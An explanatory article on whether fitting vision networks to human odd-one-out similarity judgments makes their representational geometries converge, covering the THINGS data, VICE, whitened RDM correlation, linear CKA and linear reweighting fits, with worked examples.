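# Does fitting vision models to human similarity judgments make them more alike?

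## Networks, human odd-one-out judgments and representational geometry

A vision network is a computer model that turns an image into a long list of numbers. Other software can use that list to name the object in the picture, find similar pictures or match the picture with a caption. Two networks can work about equally well for these tasks but differ in which images they represent as similar. Researchers can adjust a network's output to better match human similarity judgments, and when they do so for many networks, the adjusted outputs also become more alike. The networks may have had something in common all along, or the adjustment may cover up differences that are still there.

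The disagreement between networks and people is easy to see with three pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people who have to pick the one that doesn't belong pick the starfish. For most vision networks the answer is the cat, and Lampinen and Greff put this down to superficial features such as background color and texture. (Other triplets cause no trouble. With a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks both reliably single out the cake.)

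Papers in this field call agreement with people's similarity judgments "human alignment", or just "alignment". The term does not refer here to whether an AI system shares human intentions or values.

### Embeddings and the networks that produce them

A network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers at one chosen layer are the image's embedding. They can be treated as coordinates, so an embedding of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Training tends to put images of similar things near one another in that space.

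Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, compared twenty networks whose embeddings have between 512 and 4,096 dimensions. They took each embedding from the deepest layer that still represents the image, which in a classifier is the layer just before the class scores. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, provide some support for using a late layer, since they found that earlier layers matched human judgments less well.

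The networks differ in architecture, which is how their layers compute. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these patterns over larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, from the first layer on, updates the numbers for each patch using the numbers for all the other patches.

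The networks also differ in what they were trained to do. Eleven of Avitan and Golan's twenty are supervised, meaning that they learned to classify images from labels supplied by people. Six are self-supervised and used no labels. Several self-supervised methods make two altered copies of a photograph, by cropping or recoloring it, and train the network to give both copies similar embeddings. Another hides parts of the image and trains the network to fill them in. The remaining three networks learned from images paired with text. The best known of these is OpenAI's CLIP, whose training pulls the embedding of a photograph toward that of its caption and away from those of other captions.

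Architecture and training vary somewhat independently across the twenty networks. For example, four use the convolutional architecture ResNet-50, but one was trained as an ordinary classifier and the other three with different self-supervised objectives.

### The human judgments

The human judgments compare images from THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 types of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected them for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, using one image per object type. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three images side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object and gave no hint about what should make something odd. Workers earned ten cents per batch of 20 trials, and the median response time was just under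 three seconds.

Some workers will click at random at that rate of pay, so the researchers excluded those who answered too fast, gave overly repetitive answers or reported inconsistent ages. This removed about 15% of the data and left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people.

The collection covers fewer than one in 200 of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of its 1,854 images, and for nearly all of those it has only one person's answer. The coverage of pairs is much better. Each triplet contains three pairs, and there are only about 1.7 million possible pairs, so each pair appeared about eight times on average, with different third images.

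Odd-one-out judgments avoid two problems with asking people to rate how similar two objects are, say from 1 to 7. One person's 5 may be another person's 3, and ratings assume that people can judge degrees of similarity by introspection. In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022) also compare the odd-one-out task with one in which people see a reference object and pick the candidate most like it. The reference may suggest one prominent feature, such as redness for a fire engine, and people may then just look for the candidate with the most of it. Muttenthaler and colleagues speculate that without a reference, people have to weigh all three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to determine the choice.

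Whether people pair two images depends on the third. A fox and a cat seem a more natural pair next to a starfish than next to a wolf. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people pair them, across varying third images.

People often disagree about which object is the odd one out, which limits how well anything can predict their choices. Almost everyone will separate a candelabra from a cat and a dog, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. Hebart and colleagues measured this disagreement by having many people judge the same sets of 1,000 triplets. This gave them a noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach.

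Avitan and Golan calculated their ceiling on prediction accuracy from 1,000 triplets with about 30 answers each. They set one person's answer aside and checked whether it matched the most common answer among the rest. They repeated this for each person and averaged the results over all the triplets. If 20 of 30 people choose the first image, 6 the second and 4 the third, the first image is still the most common answer whichever person is left out, so the prediction is right for 20 of the 30 people, or 67%. Even a predictor based on complete information about the group could do no better on that triplet.

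Averaged over the whole set, Avitan and Golan's ceiling was 67.8%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give 67.22%, from an earlier set with 25 answers per triplet, and Hebart and colleagues report between 67.7% and 68.9% for different sets, each with a margin of about one point. A figure of about 67% is close enough for most purposes. Random guessing gets a third of the triplets right, so the useful range of accuracy is about 33% to 67%, and a score of 60% is about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

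When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the two answers matched 86% of the time. This probably overestimates personal consistency, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people comes from stable individual differences. The "human" judgments that researchers fit networks to pool somewhat different points of view.

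### From similarities to a choice

Researchers infer a network's odd-one-out choice from its embeddings of the three images. They compute the similarity of each pair, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining image as the odd one out.

The usual measure of similarity is the inner product, for which one multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Take a made-up network with embeddings of just two numbers, where the first number tracks orange, sandy coloring and the second tracks fur:

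- fox: (2, 1)
- starfish: (2, 0)
- cat: (0, 2)

The fox and the starfish have an inner product of 2×2 + 1×0 = 4. For the fox and the cat it is 2, and for the starfish and the cat it is 0. The fox and the starfish are the most similar pair, so the cat is the odd one out, as it is for most of the real networks.

This rule gives a bare answer, with no indication of how close the call was. To get probabilities, researchers pass the three similarities through a function called the softmax. It first gives each of the images a, b and c a weight. With S(b, c) for the similarity of b and c, the weight of a is

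w(a) = exp(S(b, c)/T)

and the weights of b and c follow the same pattern. The probability that a is the odd one out is its share of the total weight:

p(a) = w(a) / [w(a) + w(b) + w(c)]

Each image's probability depends on how similar the *other two* are. T is a "temperature", a positive number that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. With T = 1, the three exponentials in the example are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(0) = 1, which add up to 63.0. The cat gets 54.6/63.0, or 87%, the starfish gets 12% and the fox 2%. With T = 2, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, so the cat is still the predicted odd one out, but the second set looks more like the choices of a group of people who disagree. Adding the same amount to all three similarities doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between the similarities matter.

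A network's zero-shot accuracy is the share of triplets on which its unmodified embeddings give the same odd one out as the human judgments. Across the networks in Avitan and Golan's set, accuracy ranged from 37%, barely above guessing, to 54%. The best network, a large vision transformer trained to classify images, covered only about 60% of the distance between guessing and the noise ceiling.

The four versions of ResNet-50 scored between 41% and 46%, although their architecture is the same. A more careful comparison points the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their study of what makes networks agree with people, looked at groups of networks that differed in one respect only. A change of training objective within one architecture moved zero-shot accuracy substantially. A change of architecture under one objective hardly moved it, even when the networks differed a good deal in how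 well they classified images. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones either. (They used cosine similarity for these tests, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings. It nearly always gave similar or better zero-shot accuracies.)

### Geometry as a table of distances

Odd-one-out accuracy measures how well a network agrees with people. Measuring whether two networks agree with each other requires describing both in a comparable form, because their raw embeddings can't be compared directly. One network may produce 512 numbers per image and another 4,096, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other.

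Distances between images avoid this problem. A network's representational geometry is the set of distances between its embeddings of a fixed set of images, and a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, is the table that lists them. Add a pumpkin at (3, 0) to the made-up network above. Avitan and Golan use squared distances, which one gets by subtracting one embedding from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. For the fox and the cat this is (2−0)² + (1−2)² = 5. The full table is:

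| | Fox | Starfish | Cat | Pumpkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fox** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **Starfish** | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **Cat** | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| **Pumpkin** | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, so four images give six distinct distances. The 1,854 THINGS images give 1,717,731.

In this network the fox lies closer to the pumpkin than to the cat. Real networks have similar oddities. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that a standard vision transformer places lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures share texture, color or background. Mahner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by breaking down the odd-one-out choices of people and of several networks into underlying dimensions. Two raters labeled each dimension by what its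 top-scoring images had in common. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning (food, for instance). The networks had a much larger share of dimensions about appearance, or about a mixture of appearance and meaning.

An RDM leaves out some information by design. Swapping the two numbers in every embedding above, or rotating all four points together, leaves the table unchanged, but stretching only the fur number changes it. Two networks can therefore have the same geometry even if no unit in one matches any unit in the other. Ignoring such differences between units seems right when the question is whether networks organize images alike. Distances that share an image are not independent, and the whitened RDM correlation corrects for this when measuring how well two tables agree.

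The table uses distances, while the choice rule uses inner products, which grow with the length of the embeddings as well as with their closeness. In the example, the fox and the pumpkin have an inner product of 6, against 4 for the fox and the starfish, even though the starfish is nearer to the fox. The two measures always rank pairs the same way when all embeddings have the same length. Otherwise, a network's choices and its RDM are closely related but can rank pairs differently.

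### VICE, a geometry from human choices alone

Comparing networks' RDMs with a human RDM would help show whether the networks move toward people. People's embeddings can't be read directly, but VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) searches for a set of embeddings that would explain the choices people made.

VICE starts with an arbitrary list of numbers for each of the 1,854 objects and adjusts the numbers until the softmax rule, applied to the lists' inner products, predicts the human choices well. To keep the result readable, it requires every number to be nonnegative and uses a prior that pushes most of them toward zero, so that each object ends up with a few properties that apply to it. It also estimates how uncertain each number is and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value reliably above zero. For THINGS this leaves about 44 dimensions, some about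 categories and others about function, structure or color.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained VICE on an earlier, smaller release of the data, with about 1.5 million choices, and tested it on 1,000 triplets not used in training. It predicted 63.8% of the choices correctly, and the estimated ceiling was 67.3%. That is about 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling, much higher than any unmodified network in Avitan and Golan's set.

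This makes VICE a reasonable stand-in for the human geometry, with a few reservations. It gives one set of embeddings for everybody, so it assumes that people share a single representation, which the consistency figures above make doubtful. The participants were also American crowd workers, and people with other backgrounds, such as chefs judging food, might choose differently. Finally, high accuracy leaves some details of the geometry uncertain, because embeddings that differ in their finer distinctions can apparently predict the choices about equally well. Using a closely related method, Hebart and colleagues found 49 dimensions with 1.46 million choices but 66 with the full data, while accuracy stayed at about 64%.

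VICE also has a more basic limit, because it doesn't take images as input. It identifies each of the 1,854 objects only by a number and learns their embeddings entirely from people's choices. An object outside the list has no embedding until researchers collect more human judgments that include it. A network computes its embedding from the pixels, so it can handle any image. Researchers who want a model that both agrees with people and works on new images therefore have to start from a network and fit it to the judgments.

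## How the whitened RDM correlation compares two networks

The obvious way to compare two networks is with an ordinary correlation between their RDMs. This means listing the distances from both networks in the same order and checking whether the pairs of images that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. For the THINGS images, each list has about 1.7 million distances.

However, these numbers come from only 1,854 images. If a network places one image unusually far from everything else, 1,853 distances increase together, and an ordinary correlation counts that one fact 1,853 times. The whitened RDM correlation gives such repeated information less weight.

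### Why distances that share an image are not independent

The correction comes from neuroscience. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues derived it in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) for comparing models with brain recordings. A recording of someone looking at a picture is noisy, and the noise affects every distance that involves the picture.

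Suppose several pictures cause exactly the same brain activity, so all the true distances are zero, and every measured number has independent, normally distributed noise with variance s². The measured difference between pictures 1 and 2 is then the noise of one minus the noise of the other, which has variance 2s². The same is true for pictures 1 and 3. Both differences contain the noise of picture 1, so their covariance is s² and their correlation is s²/(2s²) = 0.5. Each squared distance is a sum of squares of such differences, and squaring normally distributed quantities with mean zero squares their correlation, so the two squared distances have a correlation of 0.25. The distances between pictures 1 and 2 and between pictures 3 and 4 share no noise, so they don't correlate.

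A correlation of 0.25 between distances that share an image matters even in a large RDM, where most pairs of distances have no image in common. Each THINGS distance shares an image with 3,704 others, and these small correlations all have the same sign, so their effects add up.

### The formula

Diedrichsen and colleagues collect these dependencies in a matrix called V, which has one row and one column for every distance. Its entries are 1 where a distance meets itself, 0.25 where two distances share an image and 0 everywhere else. (One can multiply V by any constant without changing the result.) The whitened correlation of two networks is

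r = (a − ā)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b − b̄) / √[(a − ā)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − ā) × (b − b̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b − b̄)]

Here a is the list of the first network's squared distances and ā is their mean, while b and b̄ are the same for the second network. The formula subtracts each list's mean from every entry in that list. The numerator measures how closely the two lists of deviations agree, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Without V⁻¹, the inverse of V, the formula would be the ordinary Pearson correlation.

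To see what V⁻¹ does, it helps to split each distance into parts:

distance between i and j = m + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The mean distance m gives the overall scale of the geometry. The term uᵢ measures how much farther image i lies from the other images than the average image does. It is large and positive for an outlier, and the u's sum to zero over all images. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, is the structure specific to pairs, such as a fox and a cat being closer than expected from how far each lies from the other images. The e's for each image also sum to zero.

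Noise disturbs these parts to very different degrees. For K images, V has three distinct eigenvalues, which give the variance of the noise along different directions in the space of possible RDMs:

| Part of the RDM | Relative variance | Number of directions | Directions for THINGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scale (m) | K | 1 | 1 |
| Distance of each image from all others (u) | K/2 | K − 1 | 1,853 |
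| Remaining pairwise structure (e) | 1 | K(K − 3)/2 | 1,715,877 |

(Diedrichsen and colleagues print K(K − 3) for the last group, but the count has to be half that for the three groups to add up to the number of distances.)

Multiplying by V⁻¹ divides each part by its variance. The overall scale has already dropped out because the formula subtracts the means. The u part gets 2/K of the weight of the e part, or 1/927 for THINGS. A single outlier affects K − 1 distances, so after whitening it still counts about as much as two distances, instead of 1,853.

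### An example with four images

The table shows how the parts add up for two made-up networks, A and B, and four images. Both networks have a mean squared distance of 5 and the same u part.

| Pair | A | B | Mean | u part, both networks | e part of A | e part of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | −1.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 and 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
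| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 and 4 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 |

Image 4 is an outlier in both networks. Otherwise, network A groups image 1 with 2 and image 3 with 4, while network B groups image 1 with 3 and image 2 with 4.

Both correlations use the same sums of products. Multiplying the u part of A by the u part of B, pair by pair, and adding up gives 6 × 1.5² = 13.5. Doing the same with the e parts gives −6. For a network compared with itself, the sums are 13.5 and 12. The ordinary correlation adds the sums as they are:

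(13.5 − 6) / (13.5 + 12) = 7.5/25.5 = 0.29

With four images, whitening divides the u sum by K/2 = 2:

(6.75 − 6) / (6.75 + 12) = 0.75/18.75 = 0.04

The ordinary correlation suggests a modest similarity between the two networks, while the whitened correlation indicates almost none. Both measures are valid, but the ordinary one gives more weight to the networks' agreement about one unusual image.

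A good reason to prefer the whitened version for brain data is that it picks the correct model more often in simulations. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings from known models, following the designs of three published experiments, two on finger movements and one on pictures of objects. Whitening substantially increased how often the method picked the model that had generated the data, in many cases to nearly the best rate that any method could reach. It helped more when they relabeled the same simulated measurements as coming from 40 conditions instead of 5. With 40 conditions, the noise in the overall scale has 40 times the variance of the noise in most other directions.

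### The link to linear CKA

Machine-learning researchers usually compare networks with linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), which starts from inner products instead of distances. For each network, one subtracts the average embedding from all the embeddings, takes the inner product of every pair of images (including each image with itself) and puts the results in a table, G. Linear CKA multiplies the two networks' tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a normalizing term, as a correlation does. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

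Linear CKA turns out to be almost the same thing as the whitened correlation. A squared distance follows from the inner products:

distance between i and j = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

All the distances that involve image i contain the same term, Gᵢᵢ. Diedrichsen and colleagues write this step as a matrix T that turns inner products into distances, and show that TTᵀ has exactly the structure of V. Multiplying by V⁻¹ therefore undoes the overlap that arose in going from inner products to distances. Up to a constant,

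sum of the products of the entries of G for A and B = aᵀ V⁻¹ b

The right-hand side is the numerator of the whitened correlation without the means subtracted. Computing the whole correlation this way gives the whitened cosine, which equals linear CKA.

We can check this with networks A and B. The overall scale now counts too. Its sum of products is 6 × 5² = 150, which whitening divides by K = 4 to give 37.5. The whitened cosine is therefore (37.5 + 0.75)/(37.5 + 18.75) = 0.68. Calculating linear CKA directly from the tables of inner products gives 19.125/28.125, also 0.68.

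In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, Williams (2025) derives linear CKA from distances without mentioning noise. Centering the RDM so that its rows and columns each sum to zero turns it into −2 times the matrix of centered inner products. The cosine between two centered RDMs is therefore linear CKA.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.04 in the example comes entirely from the overall scale. Distances are never negative, so the distances in any two networks match to some extent. Diedrichsen and colleagues note that the cosine is therefore often close to 1, and recommend comparing it with the score of a null model in which all images are equally far apart. The correlation already accounts for this baseline. Unlike linear CKA, it can also be negative.

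The scores can differ widely even with only three images. Suppose one network puts image 3 halfway between images 1 and 2, while another puts images 1 and 2 in the same place and image 3 somewhere else. The ordinary cosine of their RDMs is 1/3, which Williams shows is the lowest possible value for three points in a plane. Linear CKA is 0, and the whitened correlation is −1.

With 1,854 images, the whitened RDM correlation and linear CKA differ much less. The difference depends on the networks' effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions carry most of the variance in the embeddings. The overall scale accounts for a share of the whitened RDM's squared length equal to the effective dimensionality divided by K − 1, which is 1,853 here. Avitan and Golan give an effective dimensionality of 47 for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 architecture and 476 for DINOv2, a self-supervised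 vision transformer, so the shares are about 3% and 26%. Two networks with this CLIP model's effective dimensionality and a whitened correlation of 0.30 would have a linear CKA of 0.32. Two networks with DINOv2's effective dimensionality and the same whitened correlation would have a linear CKA of 0.48. The two scores are therefore not quite interchangeable when comparing results across papers, particularly for networks whose embeddings have high effective dimensionality.

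### What the measure ignores and what it registers

Like the RDMs it compares, the whitened correlation isn't affected by rotations of the embeddings or differences between individual units. Shifting all of a network's embeddings by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it either, because the ratios between distances stay the same.

Stretching some features more than others changes the score. In the earlier example with the fox, starfish, cat and pumpkin, tripling both numbers in every embedding leaves the whitened correlation with the original network at 1. Tripling only the fur number lowers it to 0.93, even though the embeddings still contain the same information about each image. Duplicating a unit has a similar effect, since its feature then counts twice.

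Some other similarity measures ignore such changes on purpose. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares networks with both CKA and SVCCA, a method based on canonical correlations, and points out that SVCCA, unlike CKA, gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation. The usual fit to human judgments multiplies a network's embeddings by a learned matrix. If that matrix is invertible, a measure like SVCCA would treat the network before and after the fit as identical. Fitted networks converge in how strongly they weight their features, so detecting the convergence requires a measure that is sensitive to those weights.

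Weights can have a very large effect on the score. If two networks share ten directions of variation across the images, and each also has 90 private directions, all with the same variance, their linear CKA is 10/100, or 0.10. If the variance of the private directions then falls to a tenth in both networks, each one contributes only a hundredth as much to the normalizing term, because linear CKA multiplies variances. The score rises to 10/10.9, or 0.92, even though the networks share no more information than before.

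### Whitening without noise

The statistical argument for V doesn't carry over to comparisons between two networks. An ordinary vision network gives the same embedding every time it processes the same image, so its distances have no measurement noise. V is also calculated as if all true distances were zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues made this simplification because larger distances are noisier in real recordings, and their simulations suggest that it loses little accuracy. In a network, though, any nonzero distance is a true one. A network's RDM does vary with the choice of images, and it may also change if the network is retrained from a new random starting point, but V doesn't describe either kind of variation.

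For networks, whitening is a choice of weights. It seems sensible, mostly because an image with an odd background shouldn't count a thousand times, and also because it makes the results comparable with the many papers that use linear CKA. Someone who cares about which images are outliers could reasonably prefer the ordinary correlation. A large convergence should show up in both correlations. Avitan and Golan's comparison of twenty networks before and after a fit uses the whitened one.

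It is unclear which V they used. They can't have estimated it from the RDMs themselves, although their caption suggests this by describing whitening by "the sample covariance of RDM entries". They compared only 41 RDMs, two for each network and one for VICE, and would have had to estimate about 1.5 trillion covariances among the 1.7 million distances.

Avitan and Golan most likely used the standard whitened correlation, which is linear CKA without the overall scale. They used the rsatoolbox software, whose documentation, *Comparing RDMs*, describes a whitened correlation based on a "simplified estimate" of V. Users can supply their own noise covariance for the images, but by default the source code builds V from equal and independent noise, as in the derivation above. The package doesn't need to invert V, because it gets the same result faster from the inner products.

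### Weaknesses of CKA-type scores

Williams cites a survey of more than thirty methods for measuring the similarity of representations, many of which give different numbers for the same networks. The whitened correlation is closely linked to linear CKA, so most criticisms of linear CKA also apply to it, with one important exception.

The exception concerns comparisons with many features and few images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses how linear CKA then moves toward 1 even for random, unrelated data. This could matter for the THINGS comparisons, which use 1,854 images and between 512 and 4,096 features. Two sets of 1,024 random features would have a linear CKA of about 0.36. But random features place all images at roughly the same distance from one another, so the inflation comes from the overall scale of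 the distances. Subtracting the mean distance removes it, so the whitened correlation of the two random sets would be close to zero. The paper instead recommends a debiased version of CKA, which can also take negative values.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* also cites a criticism by Davari and colleagues, who found that moving a subset of the images as a group can change CKA a lot. They could also deliberately raise or lower the score without changing how a network behaved. Whitening does not protect against this. When half of the images move away from the other half, every image's average distance from the others increases by about the same amount. The change therefore appears in the overall scale and in the pairwise part, which has full weight.

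A single shared division can produce a high score. Suppose two networks both separate living things from everything else, and this division accounts for 30% of the variance in each. The other 70% is spread evenly over 50 directions in each network, none of them shared. The networks' linear CKA is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²/50), or 0.90, and with 1,854 images the whitened correlation is also about 0.90. Human judgments of THINGS objects depend heavily on such broad categories. A high correlation between two fitted networks is therefore good evidence that they share their dominant divisions, but little evidence about whether they share finer ones.

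Conversely, two networks can have a low score even when their representations have a lot in common. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations reduces their linear CKA to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,854 images, that is about 0.07. The unmodified networks in Avitan and Golan's set typically have whitened correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with one another, and these values don't rule out a substantial common part alongside a lot of other variation.

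*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible because rescaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the geometry, and the next layer can compensate to keep the output the same. High scores are more informative. The paper also shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity on two other measures: how well the two networks' embeddings match after the best rotation and rescaling, and how well a regularized linear regression predicts one network's features from the other's.

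The choice of images also matters. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA hardly changed between random subsets of 10,000 images drawn from a large collection. A version of CKA that emphasizes close neighbors varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset. The proposed explanation is that fine details of particular images affect local similarity more than global similarity. These results suggest that the broad structure linear CKA mostly measures is stable across subsets, but they don't establish how stable the scores are for the THINGS set, which is smaller and has just one image per type of object.

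Finally, Avitan and Golan describe two tests of whether CKA can recognize networks whose identity is known. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA to deep learning in 2019, trained the same architecture from different random starting points and found that CKA could match corresponding layers. More flexible measures failed, although overfitting may explain that. In 2023 Han and colleagues treated one network as an unknown system and compared candidates with it. CKA ranked the right architecture first when it was among the candidates. When they left it out, CKA was not good at distinguishing whether the unknown system was a convolutional network or a transformer. They used noiseless activations, as in comparisons of vision networks' RDMs, so measurement noise can't explain the failure.

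## Why a linear fit can bring different networks together

A linear fit leaves the network unchanged and multiplies all its embeddings by one learned matrix, W. The matrix can strengthen some features, weaken others and mix them into new ones. Researchers choose W so that the softmax rule, applied to the new embeddings, predicts people's odd-one-out choices as well as possible. Each network gets its own matrix, but every matrix is fitted to the same human choices, and this alone can make the networks' geometries more similar.

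### What the fit optimizes

Let X be a table of a network's embeddings, with one row for each image and one column for each feature. The fitted embeddings are then XW, and the inner products of all pairs of images are

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ

Avitan and Golan look for the W that minimizes

−(1/N) Σ log p(choice in trial i) + λR(W)

N is the number of trials, and p is the probability the softmax rule gives to the image the person picked. R(W) is a penalty on W, and λ sets its strength.

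The made-up network with one number for orange coloring and one for fur gave the cat a probability of 87% and the starfish 12%. A person who picks the starfish therefore adds −log(0.12), or 2.1, to the sum in the first term, while random guessing would add only 1.1. Halving the color number in every embedding and multiplying the fur number by 1.5 makes the fox and the cat the most similar pair. The starfish's probability rises to 96%, and the same choice adds 0.04.

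People often disagree, and the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each image. Minimizing the loss therefore means matching a whole pattern of similarities, including how evenly people split on close choices.

S depends on W only through WWᵀ, so rotating the embeddings after the fit doesn't change S. W affects the geometry only by stretching or squeezing the cloud of images along a set of perpendicular directions.

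### Two ways to restrain W

For a network with 1,024 features, W has about a million entries, enough to pick up accidents of the data. Avitan and Golan restrain it with the penalty

R(W) = min over γ of ‖W − γI‖² = ‖W‖² − (tr W)²/p

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries, and p is now the number of features. The best γ is the average diagonal entry, tr W/p. In the fox example, the diagonal entries are 0.5 and 1.5, so their average is 1 and the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Multiplying all features by the same number incurs no penalty, since it only makes the predictions more or less decisive.

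This penalty comes from *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023). The earlier fit by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues penalizes ‖W‖² instead, which pulls W toward zero. When λ is very large, the first penalty leaves the network's original choices unchanged, while the second makes all similarities nearly equal, so the predictions approach random guessing. Avitan and Golan found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two penalties when each used its best λ.

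The two penalties differ in how they treat features that hardly matter for the human choices. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared stretch factors, so keeping any direction adds to the penalty, and the fit drops directions that don't improve its predictions. The penalty toward γI leaves those directions at their usual weight. They may separate two photographs of dogs, a distinction that rarely decides a triplet of randomly chosen objects.

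Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues measured the effect on a version of CLIP using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. They checked whether each photograph kept the same nearest neighbor after the fit. With the penalty toward γI, 73.7% of the photographs did, compared with only 12.2% with the penalty toward zero.

Convergence also depends on the penalty. Two networks become more similar when the fit reduces the weight of features that only one of them has, and a penalty that pulls weights toward zero encourages this. Avitan and Golan's penalty works against convergence because it pulls each network back toward its own original geometry.

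### Changing emphasis

Four images are enough to show how reweighting can bring two networks together: a brown dog, a green frog, a brown chair and a green bottle. Give each image one number for animacy (1 for animals, −1 for objects) and one for color (1 for brown, −1 for green). Network A multiplies the color number by three, so its embedding of the dog is (1, 3). Network B multiplies the animacy number by three, so its embedding of the dog is (3, 1). A third network encodes only color. Their squared distances are:

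| Pairs | Difference | A | B | Color only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and chair, frog and bottle | Animacy | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Dog and frog, chair and bottle | Color | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and bottle, frog and chair | Both | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Networks A and B encode the same two properties, but their RDMs have a correlation of −0.32. Whitening doesn't change this, because no image is an outlier. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that the networks have little in common.

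Suppose a person weights animacy three times as much as color. Network B already matches this person. A W that triples network A's animacy number and divides its color number by three changes (1, 3) to (3, 1). Both networks now have the person's geometry, so their correlation is 1.

The penalty for this W is 3.6, so a large λ might stop the fit partway. If it stopped where network A weights both properties equally, for example, the network's correlation with the person would be 0.59.

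The fit can't improve the color-only network's correlation with the person. The network gives the dog and the chair the same embedding, and any W keeps the two embeddings equal. The other distances can only grow or shrink together, so the correlation stays at −0.41, or is undefined if W makes every distance zero. Pairing images by color predicts this person's choices worse than chance, so the best the fit can do is shrink every distance to zero, which leaves its predictions at chance.

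Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a linear map from one set of embeddings to another exists if and only if every weighted sum of embeddings that equals zero in the first set also equals zero in the second. The dog's embedding minus the chair's is zero in the color-only network but not for the person, so no linear map exists from the network's embeddings to the person's.

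A fit can therefore reweight the information a network encodes, but it can't add missing information or recover information that is present only in a nonlinear form. For example, if a person grouped brown animals with green objects, no W could reproduce this grouping from the animacy and color numbers, even though together they determine it.

Some features seem to need only reweighting in real networks, while others seem to be missing. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used linear regression to predict the VICE dimensions from network embeddings. For most networks, it explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading dimensions, which matter most for human choices. Less important dimensions were harder to predict, and concepts related to sports and royalty were especially hard to recover.

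Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues added a term to their fit that preserves each image's close neighbors. They then tested whether the fit helped networks classify images from six collections, given only a few examples. It helped CLIP-type networks in most cases, though some did slightly worse on the two collections with the finest distinctions. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on two collections and hardly changed on the others. The researchers conjecture that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organize objects.

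### Diagonal, rectangular and full matrices

In the example, W needed only two numbers because each property had its own unit. A diagonal W multiplies each feature by its own weight, without mixing features. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used a diagonal matrix because it needs less data and less regularization. Psychologists had long tried to infer both the features and their weights from similarity judgments, which is hard even for simple stimuli. Peterson and colleagues took the features from a network, so they only had to learn the weights.

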